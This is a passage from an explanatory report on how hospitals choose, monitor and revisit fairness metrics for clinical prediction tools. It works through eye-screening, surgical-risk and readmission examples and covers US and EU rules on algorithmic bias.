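| High scores | 100, of whom 60 need a specialist | 150, of whom 90 do |
| Medium scores | 300, of whom 30 need a specialist | 450, of whom 90 do |
| Low scores | 1,600, of whom 10 need a specialist | 1,400, of whom 20 do |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 23% |

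The tool meets equal opportunity exactly, but it is not well calibrated, because a medium score means a 10% risk for patients with other insurance and a 20% risk for those on Medicaid. This does no harm for now. Both risks are above 5%, so all these patients should see a specialist, and all of them do. Patients with low scores have a risk of about 1% or less in both groups, so the tool correctly does not flag them.

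The hospital can't yet be sure that the tool meets the minimum standard. With only 100 cases among patients with other insurance, the 95% range for sensitivity runs from about 84% to 96%. If the tool kept finding 90% of cases, the hospital would need about 140 cases to bring the lower end up to 85%.

### The same tool with too few specialists

Now suppose some specialists leave, and the hospital has only 400 appointments instead of 1,000. The 250 patients with high scores go first. That leaves 150 appointments for 750 patients with medium scores. If the hospital trusts the tool, it has no reason to prefer one of these patients to another and might draw lots. If it corrects the calibration, it will offer these appointments to Medicaid patients, whose risk is twice as high.

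| Patients who need a specialist and see one in time | Lots among medium scores | After correcting calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Other insurance | 66 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Medicaid | 108 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Total | 174 | 180 |

The tool's sensitivity is still 90% in both groups, so the old main metric would not reveal a problem. The main metric should now be the share of patients in each group who need a specialist and see one in time. Calibration within groups, which made no difference before, is now the most important supporting metric because it determines which patients are seen first. In the diagram by Matos and colleagues, the answer to the second question has changed from the flag to the probability.

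The minimum standard has to change as well. With 400 appointments, no ranking could get 85% of each group's cases to a specialist unless it was much better at separating ill patients from healthy ones. The hospital might require that everyone with a high score is seen within three months and that at least half of each group's cases reach a specialist in time. If the hospital can't meet this lower standard, it needs more specialists rather than a different metric.

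Correcting the calibration happens to give both groups the same result here, 60%. With other numbers, an accurate ranking could leave a gap, and closing it would mean finding fewer cases overall. If the hospital can find out why the risks differ, it should base the correction on those reasons instead of on insurance. For example, if Medicaid patients have had diabetes longer or have higher blood sugar, adding those facts to the model would raise the scores of the patients at higher risk. A Medicaid patient with well-controlled diabetes would then not rank ahead of someone at greater risk.

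### Who should decide

*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* leaves the choice to developers, who pick the metric, decide which gaps to correct, and choose whether to narrow the gap or do the best for the worst-served group. Roy and colleagues instead let the hospital decide which failures are unacceptable. Runquist also writes for health system leaders, because they decide which tools to buy, and assigns each leadership role particular decisions. His paper includes a checklist to use before buying a tool, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poorer patients.

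The eye-screening example is a reason to leave the final choice to the hospital. The right metric changed when specialists left, which a developer selling the same tool to many hospitals couldn't have known. But the developer usually has far more test data. It can supply the numbers of true and false positives and negatives in each group at several thresholds, which the hospital can use to calculate sensitivity, the false positive rate and positive predictive value.

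Within the hospital, eye specialists know best what a missed case leads to, but patients know better how an unnecessary visit affects them, especially if they lose a day's pay. There is little evidence on which metrics patients prefer. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sasaki and colleagues, which found that preferred metrics differed significantly between China, France, Japan and the United States. A metric that suits the public in one country may therefore not suit the public in another, but a clinic can't infer from national preferences what its own patients would want during a shortage.

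A hospital can ask patients without naming any metric. In the shortage, for example, it could describe two plans. One finds 180 cases but gives no appointments to patients with medium scores and other insurance. The other finds 174 and gives every flagged patient some chance of an appointment. People may reasonably disagree about whether that chance is worth missing six more cases. A simple vote could neglect a small group with few members on the panel, which is a reason to set the minimum standard first and then let patients choose among the plans that meet it.

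The hospital should write down its choice of metric before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a vendor or a keen department head could search the 63 available metrics for one that makes almost any tool look fair.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The implementing rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, applies this ban to tools that support patient care decisions. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use information that measures any of the protected traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one, but the rule does not specify a fairness metric.

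In October 2025, a federal court struck down the gender identity provisions of the wider Section 1557 rule. In June 2026, the US health department, HHS, said it would keep enforcing the rest.

The duty to look for risky tools may not cover one that reads only eye photographs, since nobody enters the patient's race or age, but the general ban still applies to it. Insurance and income are not on the list, so a hospital that checked only the listed groups would not have noticed that Medicaid patients were at a disadvantage in the example.

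Passing the four-fifths rule, a familiar numerical test, doesn't settle the legal question either. Matos and colleagues note that the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture US law on disparate impact, which concerns neutral-looking policies that harm a protected group. They consider conditional statistical parity a good match for EU anti-discrimination law, but that is a scholarly interpretation, not a legal requirement.

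A second set of American rules is about to become weaker. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer, including its training data, its known risks and how well it performs. Developers still chose the fairness metric, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the information was meant to help users judge for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid and safe. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the information to a nutrition label.

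The responsible federal office, ONC, published a rule on October 28, 2026 that removes this requirement. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the change takes effect on December 28. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule already address the safety of algorithms. Most public comments opposed the removal, some on the grounds that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. That objection is strong, because those staff have to choose a metric. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

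The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. It doesn't prescribe a fairness metric. Under the original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

American hospitals will therefore have to get the information through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 facts in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. For choosing a metric, the most useful addition would be each group's results, given as patient counts, at the threshold the hospital plans to use.

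## When should the choice of metric be revisited?

The eye-screening hospital compared sensitivity between groups because it could offer an appointment to everyone the tool flagged. After specialists left, that comparison no longer showed who was going without care. New data can show whether the gap on a chosen metric has changed, but checking whether the metric still suits the decision requires looking at how staff use the score and what happens to patients afterward.

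### Ten years of surgical predictions

Fairness drift is a change in the gap between groups after a hospital starts using a model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raised the possibility in 2022, along with the question of when it should lead a hospital to pause a tool. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured it in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on about 1.57 million operations.

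The researchers left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated another whenever a detector showed that calibration had worsened across all patients combined. They recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men: accuracy and false positive rate | Grew in all three models | Returned to near the starting level for readmission, grew more slowly for death, no clear effect for pneumonia |
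| Women and men: calibration | Narrowed for pneumonia and death | Stable for pneumonia, but wider in later years than without updates |
| Black and white patients: accuracy and false positive rate | Grew for pneumonia, stable for readmission | Still present for pneumonia, though both groups' results improved |
| Black and white patients: calibration | Generally stable | Generally stable |

The calibration gap in the pneumonia model narrowed only because the scores became less accurate for men while staying about the same for women, which is an unintended form of leveling down. Updating the model improved the scores more for men than for women, so the gap reopened, although the scores did not get worse for women. Men had 91% of the operations, so poor calibration among women alone was unlikely to set off the detector.

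Accuracy was also an incomplete measure. It was higher for women from the start, yet in 2013 sensitivity was lower for women than for men, by 14 points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model. Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration but lowered its sensitivity to below the 2013 level.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They used a stricter significance level than usual but did not correct for making many comparisons. They also had too few patients of other races to include them. The results still give hospitals good reason not to count on routine updates to close a gap.

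### Noticing that a gap has changed

Quarterly gaps jump around by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for recognizing a lasting change. One option is a CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), which Roy and colleagues applied to the equalized-odds gap. In its simplest form, the chart adds up how far each gap exceeds the usual level:

running total = previous total + this quarter's gap − usual gap − allowance

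Each quarter, the chart takes the gap in sensitivity, subtracts the usual gap and an allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it is reset to zero. If it passes a set limit, the chart raises an alarm. Suppose the usual gap is 3 points, the allowance is 2 and the limit is 9. Gaps of 6, 8, 4, 9 and 8 points give totals of 1, 4, 3, 7 and 10, so the alarm comes in the fifth quarter. A rule that waited for a single gap above 10 points would have missed the change. A lower limit would raise alarms earlier but cause more false ones. Roy and colleagues measure both effects and describe their work as an initial probe, well short of a validated clinical tool.

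*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used the same kind of chart to track sensitivity through simulated changes in the patients. The chart caught lasting drops in sensitivity quickly, but the test used 200 batches of 1,000 examples redrawn from existing data. A hospital collects outcomes for a small group far more slowly.

The choice of what to monitor matters as much as the choice of chart. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests monthly or quarterly reviews and gives the example of an alert that is triggered when accuracy differs between groups by more than 10%. If 5% of patients have the disease, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 50% in one group lowers its accuracy by only 2 points, so this alert could easily miss the fall. Averages over all patients can hide even more. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should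 Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore proposes testing whether the model has become less reliable for particular kinds of patient, even when its overall performance is stable.

A new gap between groups may come from a change in equipment rather than in the patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a change in the type of X-ray machine doubled the share of women the AI would have recalled for more tests. If the clinics with the new machines mostly served one ethnic group, the increase would look like an ethnic gap in false alarms.

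### Events that make a sound metric misleading

The answers to the three questions that Matos and colleagues use to choose a metric can all change while a tool is in use.

A change in the treatment threshold is a reason to revisit the metric. The eye-screening hospital's 5% threshold is based on the judgment that finding one case is worth up to 19 unnecessary visits. Suppose a new treatment works well even when it starts late, and specialists and patients now consider finding a case worth only six unnecessary visits. The threshold rises to one in seven, or about 14%. Among patients with medium scores, those on Medicaid have a 20% risk and should still see a specialist, but those with other insurance have a 10% risk and no longer should. Correct referrals would then find 90% of cases among Medicaid patients and 60% among the others, so equal sensitivity is no longer the right goal. The calibration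 error that made no difference at 5% now leads to wrong referrals.

A change in capacity is a reason to revisit the metric, and demand can outgrow staff even if nobody leaves. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model that was switched off for a time because its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. A hospital that had been comparing sensitivity across groups would also have needed to compare how quickly staff answered alerts about each group.

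*A new use for an old score.* The surgical models in the study by Davis and colleagues follow the design of a calculator that helps patients and doctors discuss an operation. That use calls for good calibration, and the researchers found no clear difference in calibration between women and men in 2013. If a hospital instead used the pneumonia score to hand out a limited number of breathing-therapy sessions, the 18-point gap in sensitivity would matter, because women who were going to develop pneumonia would miss out more often. (The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 34 points.)

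A hospital should revisit its choice of metric when it changes how it records the outcome. In the earlier example with missing diagnoses, the records did not show a 24-point gap in true sensitivity. If the clinic started testing everyone, that gap would appear immediately, even though the model had not become worse. A hospital that changes its definition or test should record the outcome both ways for a while, so that it can distinguish a new fault from an old one that has just become visible.

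The choice of metric should be revisited when the patient population changes. Suppose the test in Paulus and Kent's example serves two groups that both have 20% prevalence, so half of its flags are correct in each group and predictive parity holds. The hospital then takes over a clinic with many healthy patients from group B, and prevalence in that group falls to 10%. Only 31% of group B's flags are now correct, although the test's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

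### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

A model that works can also distort the data that a hospital later uses to judge it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days. Two groups each have 1,000 patients, 800 with a 5% risk and 200 with a 30% risk, and the model estimates every risk correctly. The hospital offers a home-visit program to everyone with a risk of at least 20%, and the program halves the risk of those who join. In group A, 90% of patients offered the program join, but only 30% do in group B, perhaps because more patients in group B work during the day.

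| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged patients who join the program | 180 | 60 |
| Predicted readmissions among flagged patients | 60 | 60 |
| Actual readmissions among flagged patients | 33 | 51 |
| Actual readmission rate among flagged patients | 16.5% | 25.5% |
| Readmissions among unflagged patients | 40 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 45% | 56% |
| Measured AUROC | 0.64 | 0.70 |

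Without the program, sensitivity would be 60% and AUROC 0.72 in both groups. Group A has had more help from the program, which makes the model seem to overestimate that group's risk by a wide margin and to serve it worse on every measure in the table.

If the hospital recalibrated the model for group A based on these figures, it would harm the group's high-risk patients. Their 30% scores would become 16.5%, below the threshold for the program, so they would lose their home visits and their readmissions would rise from 33 back to 60. The next audit would show that the model underestimates their risk.

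The hospital can avoid the mistake by checking the flagged patients who didn't join the program. Six of the 20 in group A and 42 of the 140 in group B are readmitted, which is 30% in both. But group A's 20 patients give a margin of error of about 20 points, and people who decline a program may differ from those who join. If a trial has shown that the program halves risk, the hospital can instead double the 27 readmissions among group A's participants and add the six among those who didn't join, which gives the predicted 60. Either method requires a record of who received the program. With that record, the hospital can also see the real inequality, which is that group B's flagged patients are a third as likely to join.

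If a model overestimates risk, that doesn't prove the treatment it prompts is working, because general improvements in care or changes in the patients can also make its predictions too high. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, which predicts death in the hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

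### A review procedure

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* reports that governance frameworks are inconsistent about what counts as drift and how to respond to it, and it calls for minimum standards that include monitoring by patient group. The eye-screening hospital could write its own rules on one page.

| Part | The hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| Written rationale | We compare sensitivity because we have appointments for everyone flagged, specialists confirmed the diagnoses in our trial, and a case is worth up to 19 unnecessary visits |
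| Fixed dates | Check the gaps every quarter, using the latest 12 months of patients; reconsider the metric every year |
| Trigger events | Too few appointments, a new treatment, a new camera or software version, a new definition of retinopathy, a merger, or any new use of the score |
| Named owner | The head of the eye clinic, with a deputy |
| Pausing rule | Investigate if measured sensitivity in any group is below 85%; pause if the whole 95% range is below 85%, or if the vendor installs a version that nobody has tested locally |

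The rationale is useful because someone can check whether each reason in it is still true. When one no longer is, the choice of metric should be reviewed, even if no review is scheduled.

The pausing rule allows for chance variation. If a group has 100 cases and the measured sensitivity is 80%, the range is about 72% to 88%, and the hospital should investigate. If the measured sensitivity is 74%, the range is about 65% to 83%, and the hospital should stop relying on the tool for that group. To keep measuring sensitivity after the trial, the hospital must keep sending a random sample of unflagged patients to specialists.

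Whether to pause the tool also depends on how patients would be screened without it. If specialists can read the photographs themselves, a pause makes screening slower and more expensive. If there would be no screening at all, a tool that finds 74% of cases may be worth keeping, and the hospital might lower the threshold for the affected group while it looks for the cause.

These rules may have little effect without a named owner. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports, based on interviews, that people who work with these models commonly see them fail after conditions change, sometimes only for certain groups. The health policy institute Duke-Margolis (2026) wants health systems to define who owns a tool's risks for as long as the tool is in use.

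### What accreditors and regulators ask for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, patient groups and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It asks hospitals to identify who is responsible for monitoring their AI tools, to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and to look for bias before and after a tool goes into use. It also recommends that vendors tell hospitals about updates, which may require an unplanned check.

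The guidance covers much of the procedure above, but it sets no fixed interval, fairness metric or rule for pausing. It is also about checking a tool's performance, not whether the hospital is still measuring the right kind.

CHAI (2026) added governance playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification covers a hospital's oversight of AI, not individual tools. Joint Commission executives told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need some kind of registry of their AI products and must track changes to them. They had considered specifying who should sit on the oversight team, but dropped the idea because in some small hospitals one person fills several roles.

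That flexibility makes certification practical for small hospitals but limits what patients can learn from a certificate. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first health network to earn one. A certified network has a process for finding bias but may still be comparing groups on a metric that is no longer appropriate.

The FDA deals with manufacturers, so its rules cover changes to the tool rather than to a hospital's metric. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make updates that the FDA has authorized in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer does not need a new application for each change the plan covers. The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan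 describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

Under the FDA's December 2024 version, the manufacturer chooses the performance metrics and pass marks in advance, and compares the updated device with both the original device and its latest version. If a change fails for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. Altering the plan generally requires a new application. Planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to give an old score a new purpose.

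### Choosing a flattering metric

A hospital that is free to change its metric can do so to hide a problem. In the pneumonia model that Davis and colleagues followed, the accuracy gap between women and men grew, while the calibration gap shrank only because men's scores got worse. A hospital could have switched from accuracy to calibration and announced progress.

Forbidding changes to the metric would not solve this, because an outdated metric can just as easily make a system look better than it is. During the shortage of specialists, the eye clinic could truthfully have reported 90% sensitivity in both groups even though about two in five patients who needed a specialist did not see one in time.

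The FDA's rules for manufacturers suggest some safeguards that a hospital could adopt:

- It writes down the event that justifies the change, and the new metric and minimum standard, before anyone calculates results on the new metric.
- It reports the old and new metrics side by side for at least a year, and recalculates the new one for earlier years where the data allow.
- A committee that includes patients, and not the tool's owner, approves the change.
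- The old minimum standard stays in force until the committee has approved a replacement.

These safeguards work best when the reason for the change comes from outside the data, such as a new treatment or a staff shortage, and are harder to apply when the results prompt the change. In the home-visit example, the hospital would discover the problem from poor calibration in group A, and setting that figure aside would make its model look better. The committee should therefore ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the hospital's explanation, such as the readmission rate among flagged patients who never joined. It should also ask for the enrollment figures, 90% in group A and 30% in group B, which the hospital may be less willing to publish.
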